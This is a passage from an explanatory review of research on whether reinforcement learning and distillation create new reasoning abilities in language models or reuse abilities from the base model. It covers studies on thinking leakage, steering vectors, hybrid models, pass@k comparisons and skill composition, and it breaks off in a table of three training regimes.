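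Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three Qwen3 models with RL in non-thinking mode, rewarding only correct final answers. On 90 competition problems, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, still well below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many expressions such as "wait". The researchers call this thinking leakage, meaning that the model improved by using reasoning in non-thinking mode that it could already do in thinking mode.

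The first of three tests of this explanation exaggerated the training by using the weights W₀ + cΔW, where W₀ is the original weights, ΔW is the change that RL made, and c is greater than 1. Accuracy reached 72% at c = 3, and it did not exceed that of thinking mode at any value of c. About half of the responses at c = 3 also contained the marker that closes a block of reasoning, although the model had never opened one. In all the exaggerated models, this marker typically appeared 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in real thinking mode. The original model never produced it in 1,260 non-thinking responses. The reward did not depend on the marker, so its appearance is hard to explain unless training had moved the model towards its existing thinking mode.

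In the second test, Zhu and colleagues moved activations between the two models. They used only the original model to compute eight directions per layer that separate the two modes. As the RL-trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its activations along these directions with those of the original model. Accuracy fell from 41% to 24%, which removed 75% of the gain over the original model's 19% in that experiment. The reverse replacement raised the original model's accuracy to 30%, transferring half of the gain. Replacing activations along eight directions chosen for their high variance removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%, so part of the transfer may not be specific to thinking.

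The third test looked for the gate. If the empty block keeps the model in non-thinking mode, some heads must carry information from it to the rest of the response. Zhu and colleagues measured how far an intervention moved the activations towards thinking mode as

α = (δ · v) / ‖v‖²,

where v is the average difference between the two modes on the same text and δ is the shift that the intervention causes. An α of 0 means no movement towards thinking mode, and 1 means the full distance. Stopping the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block from seeing it gave an α of 0.78 in the 8B model, compared with 0.03 for random heads. RL itself had given an α of 0.56. Copying the output of just one of these heads from the RL-trained model into the original produced 44% of the RL shift.

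These heads closely match the gate in the toy example, as they suppress a behaviour the model can already produce. However, this test measured activations on fixed text, not accuracy. The component of the RL shift perpendicular to v was also slightly larger than the component along v, so training changed more than the mode.

### Why a reward for correct answers opens the gate

The RL method, GRPO, compares several responses to the same question. It gives each response a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of five with one correct response, the correct one gets a weight of +1.79 and each wrong one gets −0.45.

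Correct responses tended to resemble thinking mode slightly more than wrong ones did, so reinforcing them also reinforced thinking. Zhu and colleagues found that α rose by 0.0075 after one training step from the original model, but fell by 0.0022 when they shuffled the weights within each group. A correlation between long or reflective answers and correctness was enough, without any reward for that style.

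Leakage also occurs with other training methods. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation on two Qwen3 models and MiniCPM4.1-8B. Without changing any weights, they added the average difference between thinking and non-thinking activations to each original model in non-thinking mode, which reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain. When they subtracted the part of this direction that training had added, nine trained models lost 42% to 79% of their gain. The same correction improved accuracy in two models that had moved away from thinking mode and become less accurate, which suggests that it doesn't merely damage the models.

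Training still had an advantage over steering. With steering, Qwen3-8B needed about 14,600 tokens per answer to reach 45% accuracy, while the best trained version reached 47% with 9,300. Training may therefore have made the existing reasoning more concise as well as more accessible. Liu and Honavar also caution that the gain that remains after their correction could be new ability or leakage along other directions.

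Adding the direction to the best of the trained Qwen3-8B models raised its accuracy from 47.2% to 55.3%, just short of the original model's 55.7% in thinking mode. These averages show no general improvement over the original model's thinking mode, but they can't rule out that training taught the model to solve a few problems it couldn't solve before.

Thinking leakage is strong evidence that training can switch on a behaviour without targeting it. It is weaker evidence about what pretraining provides, because users could already get the ability by selecting thinking mode, and the "original" models had already been post-trained to use both modes.

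## Do base models already contain the reasoning steps of thinking models?

The experiments on thinking leakage started from models that could already think at length, so they show little about what pretraining provides. Other researchers have compared thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, with the base models they were trained from. Their results suggest that RL mostly uses what the base model already has, while distillation may add something new, though the evidence about distillation is weaker.

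### A direction the base model has but does not use

Thinking models often backtrack, meaning they stop partway through a solution, write something like "Wait", and try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a thinking model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama on reasoning written by its much larger model R1.

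They had the distilled model respond to 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. They then ran the same texts through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10 of 32. For each model, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the overall average activation from the average shortly before backtracking. The best place to measure was 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence.

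The vector from the base model made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither vector made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues found much smaller effects when they instead added the average activation, scaled up the existing activations, or added vectors for deduction or for restating the problem. Adding random noise made "wait" somewhat more common, but far less so than adding the backtracking vector. The base model's vector did not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but" in the output vocabulary, so it must work through the layers after layer 10.

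The vector causes backtracking only in the distilled model, so the later part of the mechanism, which turns that direction into backtracking, seems to be missing from the base model, or blocked. This looks more like new composition than a complete dormant circuit, because fine-tuning seems to have given an existing representation a new use. In a summary of the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues similarly say that the base model represents some concept upstream of backtracking, but only the distilled model has learned to use it to backtrack.

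The base model computed its activations while processing the distilled model's text. Detecting that an argument is about to change direction helps a model predict the text that follows, even if it would never generate such a change itself. The vector may therefore come from the base model's ability to recognize reasoning, which does not require any circuit for producing it.

However, the base model could have a backtracking circuit even though it failed to backtrack. The same model seemed almost unaffected by misleading cues in chat format but followed them readily in plain text. Similarly, it might have a backtracking circuit that works only in certain kinds of text, such as transcripts of people correcting themselves. The measure could also miss some backtracking because it counts only two words.

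The vector explains only part of backtracking even in the distilled model. It is present to some degree in much of the text, even where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. It triggers backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, so Ward and colleagues suspect the model combines several signals. They do not know what the vector represents, and their tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive. They studied only one pair of models and present the result as an existence proof.

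### Rebuilding a thinking model from its base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) extended the question from backtracking to the full range of reasoning steps. They added a few parts to the base model and measured how much of the thinking model's performance this recovered, an approach they call constructive model diffing.

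Venhoff and colleagues first sort the thinking model's reasoning into types of step by averaging its activations over each sentence and training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the averages. Most SAEs have thousands of features, but theirs have 5 to 15, so each feature has to cover a broad type of sentence. A language model then reads examples of each type and names it. The types for the distilled Llama model included planning next steps, recalling formulas and verifying intermediate steps ("Wait, but hold on, is that correct?"). The types seem fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one SAE from five random starts, an average of 93% of the features matched between pairs of runs.

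Next, they train a steering vector for each type of step. They run the thinking model's text through the base model and find the positions where the two models predict different next tokens. The SAE assigns each of these positions to a type. They then adjust that type's vector so that adding it to the base model's activations makes the thinking model's token more likely. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the vector's strength.

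Finally, they combine the two models into a hybrid without changing the base model's weights. If both models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. If they disagree, the SAE uses the thinking model's activations to select a type of step, and the corresponding vector steers the base model, which then chooses the token.

They measure success by the share of the gap recovered,

(H − B) / (T − B),

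where H, B and T are the accuracies of the hybrid, the base model and the thinking model. A value of 0 means no improvement over the base model, and 1 means that the hybrid matches the thinking model.

### Why the conclusion changed

The first version of the study, from October 2025, reported that the hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap between the base and thinking models. The highest recovery came from pairing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a thinking model trained first on demonstrations and then with RL. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model scored 63.4%, the hybrid 84.4% and QwQ 86.4%. The hybrid used steering on only 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that thinking models mainly learn when to use mechanisms already acquired in pretraining.

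The version presented at ICML 2026 limits this conclusion to RL. It uses a revised method and nine pairs of models. Four of the thinking models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, trained only with RL. Another four are distilled from R1, and the ninth is QwQ. The table compares the two versions. The earlier results are for MATH500 alone, and the later ones also include grade-school problems from GSM8K and a second set of competition problems.

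| Thinking model | Gap recovered, October 2025 | Gap recovered, ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, four sizes | Not tested | About 76% on average |
| QwQ-32B | 91% | About 20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57% | About 15–20% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60% | About 15–20% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4% | About 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18% | About 0% |

Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for distilled models, although the individual benchmark results average closer to 8%. They infer that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

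The large drop for QwQ shows how much these figures depend on the method. In the October version, the hybrid tried several steering strengths at each steered position and kept the token to which the thinking model assigned the highest probability, so the thinking model helped choose the words. In the later version, the small trained network sets the strength instead. This change could explain much of the drop, but the training of the vectors and the set of benchmarks also changed.

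The first version's own controls had already weakened its conclusion. Alongside the vectors for each type of step, it used a general vector for reasoning of every type. These are the MATH500 results for Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ:

| Steering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector and random directions | 77.2% |
| General vector and randomly chosen types of step | 77.8% |
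| Full hybrid | 84.4% |

About two thirds of the 21-point gain did not depend on applying the right vector at the right time. The general vector mostly changed the base model's style, from terse numbered steps to fuller explanations that restated the problem and checked intermediate results. Only the other third or so of the gain supports the claim about specific reasoning steps.

Recovery also varied around the 76% average for RL. The 7B and 32B models recovered only about 50% to 60% of the gap on the two sets of competition problems, so the average depends on higher recoveries from smaller models and easier problems. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. In one of the October tests, Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.8% on GSM8K and its distilled version scored 94.2%, so one percentage point equaled 29% of the gap.

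### What the thinking model contributes

Venhoff and colleagues argue that the hybrid cannot succeed by memorising outputs because it uses so few vectors and steers so few tokens (about 5% to 12% for the RL-trained pairs). But the thinking model also runs on every new problem alongside the base model, and can pass information about the solution to the base model.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much information the steering can carry. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the hybrid steers 100 of them, choosing from 15 vectors each time. The choice of positions can carry up to about 460 bits, and the choice of vectors about 390 more. A whole-number answer from 0 to 999 needs only 10 bits. The system was not trained to send answers this way, but the small number of vectors does not rule out substantial help from the steering.

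The vectors more likely help by correcting errors. The hybrid steers only where the base model's first choice differs from the thinking model's. Suppose the base model gives subtracting a probability of 55% and adding, the correct step, 45%. Almost any push away from its first choice would fix the mistake, whatever type of step the vector is meant to represent. The base model would need to be able to add, but it would not need to recognize that it should check its work.

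Like any vector optimised to produce a behaviour, these vectors can also add information of their own, because they are trained to produce the thinking model's tokens. One useful test would be to let a classifier that reads only the base model's activations decide when to steer. Another would be to check whether the hybrid tends to give the same wrong answers as the thinking model. If it does, it is probably copying the thinking model's solution.

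These concerns apply to both kinds of thinking model, so they don't explain why hybrids recover so much more of the gap after RL than after distillation. Differences in writing style may explain it. After RL, a model's text should stay fairly close to what the base model might have written, while a distilled model picks up another model's habits and phrasing. A single vector per type of step may be enough to make up for a small difference in style but not a large one, even if the base model has the same reasoning steps in both cases.

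Venhoff and colleagues present two findings as independent support for their conclusion. The hybrids recover more of the gap for RL-trained models than for distilled ones, and the vectors reach a lower loss on held-out text. However, both results use the same vectors, and a smaller difference in style would produce both. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that recovery may be low for distilled models because the vectors were poorly optimised. The lay summary of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* is less cautious and attributes the low recovery to distillation having taught "genuinely new skills".

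The result for RL is therefore better supported than the one for distillation. It shows that the base model can carry out many of the necessary steps when a thinking model is used to identify where the base model's choices go wrong. The low recovery for distilled models is consistent with distillation having created new reasoning steps, as is the base Llama model's failure to backtrack in the experiment by Ward and colleagues. But the low recovery could also mean that the search for vectors failed.

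### How much of the RL gain is formatting?

The ICML version gives the base model a bare question-and-answer prompt, so part of the gap between base and thinking models could come from how they present their answers. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this part separately in a small model.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers in the required format. They then trained one SAE on activations from the original model and all the saved checkpoints, so that each feature keeps the same direction throughout training. Separately trained SAEs would have numbered their features arbitrarily. For each feature, they measured how its average activation changed from the start of training to the end.

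The changes were gradual, and most of the large ones were in about ten features. They were also concentrated near the output. The largest change at layer 27 of 28 was more than four times the largest at layer 6. RL strengthened features for arithmetic operators, mathematical typesetting and breaks between steps. It weakened features for the people, objects and units in a problem, and for connecting text.

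Du and colleagues then added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model at layer 27. They scored each answer twice, once requiring the format and once ignoring it.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

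The paper reports that steering recovers around 80% of the gain from RL, but by these scores it recovers slightly more than the full gain. Steering in random directions did not have the same effect, and doubling the steering strength reduced accuracy to zero.

Most of the gain from RL is in formatting. The share of answers that are both correct and well formatted is roughly the share that are correct multiplied by the share that are well formatted. If RL had only made the model use the format more often, this product would have risen from 0.025 to 0.147, which is 87% of the actual increase from 0.025 to 0.164. The improvement in correct answers is also too small to be reliable. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, on which the original model would have solved 33, the steered model 40 and the RL-trained model 37.

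This is good evidence that the model could already solve these problems, but it does not identify a dormant reasoning circuit. The directions were added at layer 27, which has almost no layers after it, so they mostly act by changing which tokens the model writes. The model was also an instruct model, so it had already been through post-training.

Training for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate raised accuracy in mathematics from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format, and 98% of answers used the required format. About 86% of the strengthening of the features had come much earlier, in the first 50 steps.

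In a separate comparison, adding worked examples to the prompt also raised the original model's accuracy. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% the model reached after RL. On the harder competition problems in MATH500, it rose from 36.0% to only 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL. The gain from worked examples was nearly as large as the gain from RL on GSM8K, but only about a third as large on MATH500.

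Du and colleagues also found a set of features that matters for arithmetic. Removing it from the RL-trained model lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH500, counting correct answers in any format. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the arithmetic features barely changed scores on a test of general knowledge.

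Turning these features up to a fixed level in the original model raised accuracy by only 6 points, while RL raised it by about 34. The features gradually fade as the original model writes, but they stay active in the RL-trained model. In terms of the toy example, the gate has to stay open throughout the solution, and a constant push cannot keep it open. RL may have strengthened a weak existing mechanism for this, or it may have built a new one. The hybrid models avoid the problem because the thinking model selects what to add at each token.

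RL can also help by suppressing competing features. In a base model specialised in mathematics, the features RL suppressed most were active on malformed characters, stray code and long runs of blank lines. This resembles lowering the competing logit in the toy example.

### Features kept and features replaced

The comparison by Venhoff and colleagues used models from different developers, trained on different data. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared more closely matched models by training two copies of the same base model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the other by GRPO with a reward based only on the final answer. They did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the main comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

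Both methods improved mathematics, but they had different effects on other subjects:

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| After SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After RL | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After RL | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

To compare the internals, they trained crosscoders on the models' middle layers. For each feature, they compared the lengths of its directions in the two models using the score

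‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖).

A score of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally, 1 means only the tuned model has it, and 0 means only the base model has it. Most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training. But after SFT, many features scored above 0.8 and a noticeable number scored near 0, while after RL few scored at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern.

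This agrees with the idea that RL mostly reuses the base model's features, while SFT on another model's reasoning replaces more of them. However, Shi and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, and the earlier experiments on compiled models showed that a higher learning rate alone can turn a recoverable change into a destructive one. How far each training run moved the weights may therefore matter more than whether it used demonstrations or rewards.

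Their crosscoders also use the original training penalty, which Minder and colleagues found can make shared features look exclusive to one model. Some features that SFT seems to have added may therefore exist in the base model too. This error should affect both comparisons, but it could be larger for SFT if SFT changed how strongly the models use many shared features.

Shi and colleagues also found that the 50 features most specific to the SFT model stayed largely the same from one checkpoint to the next, while those most specific to the RL model kept changing until late in training. They interpret this as a gradual search for useful features. But if hardly any features are specific to the RL model, small random differences could determine which ones rank in the top 50. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that features from separately trained crosscoders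 may not correspond.

### Can a few features carry the improvement?

Shi and colleagues also looked for features that explain why RL on mathematics helped with other subjects. From five multiple-choice tests, they took questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not, then selected features that were more active in the RL model on these questions. Fifty features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B met their threshold on all five tests.

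Setting these features to zero in the RL models made them fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Setting them to a high fixed value in the base models led those models to answer 13% to 56% of the same questions correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the relevant circuitry but does not normally activate it, which is almost exactly the dormant-circuit hypothesis.

The results for the base models are less impressive when compared with random guessing. The experiment used only questions these models had got wrong, so they started with a score of zero and changing their answers could not lower their scores. The table compares their scores with those expected from random guessing. It includes two tests, LogiQA and PIQA, that were not used to select the features.

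| Test | Random guessing | Qwen3-4B-Base, features raised | Qwen2.5-7B, features raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 36% | 13% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 36% | 24% |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | 21% | 14% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38% | 56% |
| ARC-Challenge | About 25% | 33% | 40% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 23% | 24% |
| PIQA | 50% | 28% | 33% |

Results are above the guessing rate in both models only on SciQ, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, and below it in both on the two new tests. Shi and colleagues report no control that raises random features by the same amount, which would show how much of the improvement comes from disturbing the model's answers. Disturbance could also explain the drop in the zeroing experiment, because the RL models began with a perfect score on these questions and could only get worse.

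Some of the improvement may also have a simpler cause, which is that RL made the test format easier for the models to handle. Before RL, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing among five options would give, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. A gap this large probably reflects difficulty with the format as well as missing knowledge. If so, RL on mathematics may have helped Qwen3-4B express knowledge it already had, much as it helped the smaller Qwen model present its solutions in the required format.

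## Can reinforcement learning build procedures the base model lacked?

Most of the debate over this question relies on repeated sampling. If a base model can already solve a problem given enough attempts, the argument goes, then RL did not have to create the ability. The usual measure is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

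Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k at large k, averaged over a test, estimates the share of problems a model can solve at all.

### How a more accurate model can solve fewer problems

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 1% of attempts and the second in 0.2%. RL raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero.

| | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 256 attempts |
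|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6% | 17% | 66% |
| After RL | 30% | 50% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL-trained model has fifty times the base model's success rate. But the RL-trained model can solve only one of the two problems, so the base model overtakes it at about 140 attempts.

RL can cause this loss of ability on a problem because GRPO learns only from groups in which some responses succeed and others fail. With eight responses per group, 7.7% of the base model's groups contain a success on the first problem, but only 1.6% do on the second. Training therefore mostly reinforces whatever works on the first problem, and if the second needs a different approach, the model uses that approach less often.

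Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossovers in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training with GRPO, testing it on 821 new olympiad-level problems:

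| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while most of the drop in the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) came later. This drop also varies with the algorithm. Of six RL algorithms compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on these problems.

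Most of the problems a model can solve after RL are ones the base model could already solve. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

Guessing could inflate these numbers, since 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to an AIME problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME24, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. Programs that must pass a series of tests are much harder to guess, and the results on coding problems were similar.

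Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. On two AIME24 problems, the RL-trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical solutions. They conclude that the base model could already produce these solutions. But perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose the base model is almost certain to write all but five tokens of a 1,000-token solution, and gives each of those five a probability of 0.01. The five tokens make the solution ten billion times less likely but raise its perplexity by only about 2%.

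A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts both had. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation can add reasoning patterns while current RL methods do not. This agrees with the results from hybrid models.

### Amplifying one habit from pretraining

If RL mainly reweights what pretraining supplied, its effects should depend on the pretraining data. Few developers publish theirs, so Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data included up to three sets of solved mathematics problems, each in a recognisable format. Two sets gave solutions as computer code and the third in ordinary language. The researchers then applied RL on grade-school problems, rewarding only correct answers.

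Within one pass through the problems, the model came to use a single format almost exclusively. Accuracy rose fastest during this change, but pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved some answers in the other formats and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same final accuracy.

The format a model used most before RL was not always the one it used most afterward. One small model wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in the other before RL, but the second format was dominant afterward. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, that format became dominant instead, although its answers were less accurate, and the final model performed worse. A 1-billion-parameter model ended up answering mostly in ordinary language, which had been its rarest format.

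This is good evidence that RL amplifies habits from pretraining, because Zhao and colleagues had trained those habits into the model. But a format that accounts for 28% of answers is hardly dormant. The choice of format also doesn't explain the whole gain, since a model pretrained on a single format improved with RL too.

### Learning to combine known functions

The argument that reinforcement learning can build new abilities starts with tasks that are unlikely to appear in the pretraining data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of letters and tested whether a model that knows two of them, f and g, can learn to compute f(g(x)).

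A blog post with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), describes the two stages of training. In the first, the model sees each function's definition and learns to predict its output through rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own attempts that reached the right answer. In the second, the model sees the functions' names, such as func_16, but not their definitions, and has to work out the result of one function or of several nested ones.

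RL on single functions did not teach the model to nest them. When the training data included some problems with two nested functions, the model also improved on much deeper nesting than it had practised. Rejection fine-tuning on nested problems did not have this effect. The skill carried over to the Countdown number task, provided the model had already learned that task's basic skills.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found similar reuse within Countdown itself. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and with tree shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

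Yuan and colleagues' results also depend on the depth of nesting. With one function, and to a lesser extent with two, the starting model catches up with the RL-trained one if it has enough attempts. With three or more, the RL-trained model stays well ahead even when both have many attempts, which they take as evidence of a new skill.

RL could produce the same pattern just by making each step more reliable. Suppose the model applies each function correctly 30% of the time before RL and 95% afterwards. On a problem that requires two functions, the starting model succeeds in 9% of attempts, so 64 attempts are almost always enough. On one that requires eight, it succeeds about once in 15,000 attempts and has a 6% chance of solving the problem in 1,000, while the RL-trained model solves it 66% of the time on the first attempt. Judged by pass@k, RL would appear to have amplified an existing ability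 on the short problems and created a new one on the long ones, although it changed only the reliability of each step.

The starting model may also have learned to handle nested functions from computer code. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that it is hard to separate a new skill from the amplification of existing patterns in a large pretrained model. We would expect the rapid generalization to deeper nesting if RL had connected the new functions to an existing procedure, but it would also fit a new procedure that happens to be general.

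### Merging small steps into larger ones

To control what the model learned before RL, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer transformer on an artificial grammar with 20 letters. Each rule expands a letter into a string of two to six letters, or contracts that string back into the letter. The pretraining text consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the RL task, the model had to contract a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward for ending on the right letter, even if some steps were invalid.

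On the harder problems, contracting one string at a time takes more than 256 tokens, so the model needs shortcuts. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", "bae" can contract directly to "a". The model can also make two unrelated contractions at once. Abdulsalam and colleagues can check each shortcut because they know all the rules.

The pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

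RL first made single contractions more reliable. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most merged steps had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this process chunking.

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The difference comes from how the two methods treat failures. Suppose n of the G responses in a group succeed, and a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Whether GRPO encourages the shortcut depends on the sign of

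k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If two of four responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, GRPO discourages the shortcut because its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains on both successes, including the one with the shortcut.

RL still depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. When the pretraining text rarely contained several contractions in a row, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. Adding more contractions without chaining them made little difference.

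A merged step, which replaces two contractions with one, seems to require something the pretrained model lacked. The pretrained model wrote the intermediate string "bc" and read it back before the second contraction. To go straight from "bae" to "a", the RL-trained model must either combine the two contractions internally or memorise a new rule. Combining them would be new composition and memorising a rule would be creation, unless the pretrained model already had the necessary connections and did not use them.

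Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the results of a second experiment, in which Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. They replaced each logic gate with an unfamiliar symbol. They used SFT to teach the model what the symbols meant and how to remove one gate at a time, then applied GRPO with a limit of 128 tokens. On 160 problems that required merged steps, the RL-trained model solved 57 within 16 attempts, whereas the SFT model rarely solved any in 1,024. Every step in the successful solutions was valid.

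The variable names changed between problems, so the model could not reuse memorised strings. In the table, "xor" means that exactly one of two inputs is true, so "Y xor Y" is always false.

| Merged simplification | Necessary during RL | Correct uses in new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
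| (X and Y) or X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model applied what it had learned to a closely related case but not to a different kind of simplification. This result is the strongest evidence here that RL can produce a general procedure the starting model rarely used.

However, the starting model failed because of the token limit. With more tokens, it could probably have solved many of these problems one gate at a time, so RL may have taught it how to solve them more briefly rather than how to solve them at all. The starting model had also been through SFT, so it was not a base model. Qwen3-4B may have learned to combine logical steps in pretraining, and SFT, which taught it to take them one at a time, may have suppressed that ability. The simplification in the last row of the table is some evidence against this explanation, because it is a standard law of logic that Qwen3-4B had probably seen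 in pretraining, yet RL did not bring it out.

### RL before pretraining is finished

RL might also have different effects at different stages of pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied RL to its checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32. From 10 billion tokens onwards, applying RL directly worked about as well as SFT followed by RL.

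When SFT came before RL, SFT raised pass@32 and RL then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the earlier SFT stage causes the narrowing that others have attributed to RL. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the training problems refines them during RL, while a model that hasn't must find its own.

Thirty-two attempts are too few to support this conclusion. In the two-problem example, the RL-trained model leads by 50% to 17% at 32 attempts, although it can no longer solve one of the problems. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied RL directly to base models, without an SFT stage, and still found crossovers at larger k. Longer RL training may matter too. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study which reported that prolonged RL let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive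 sampling.

Other results from the same checkpoints suggest that RL needs existing successes to build on. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterwards. RL helped less on harder competition problems. Pretraining on an extra 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics made the gains from RL much larger, while a model four times the size gained no more than the original. Some RL runs that started between 4 and 10 billion tokens produced no improvement, and the GSM8K gains exclude those runs.

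### When there is nothing to reinforce

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides have studied models in different starting states. Before RL, Qu measures how often the model produces a complete solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest practical k, and how reliably it performs each necessary skill when told exactly what to do, scored by its weakest skill. Together, the two measures define three regimes.

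| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual skills | Expected effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Within reach | Reliable | Makes existing solutions more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Rare | Reliable | Can teach the combination if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Rare | Missing or unreliable | Little, until other training supplies the skills |

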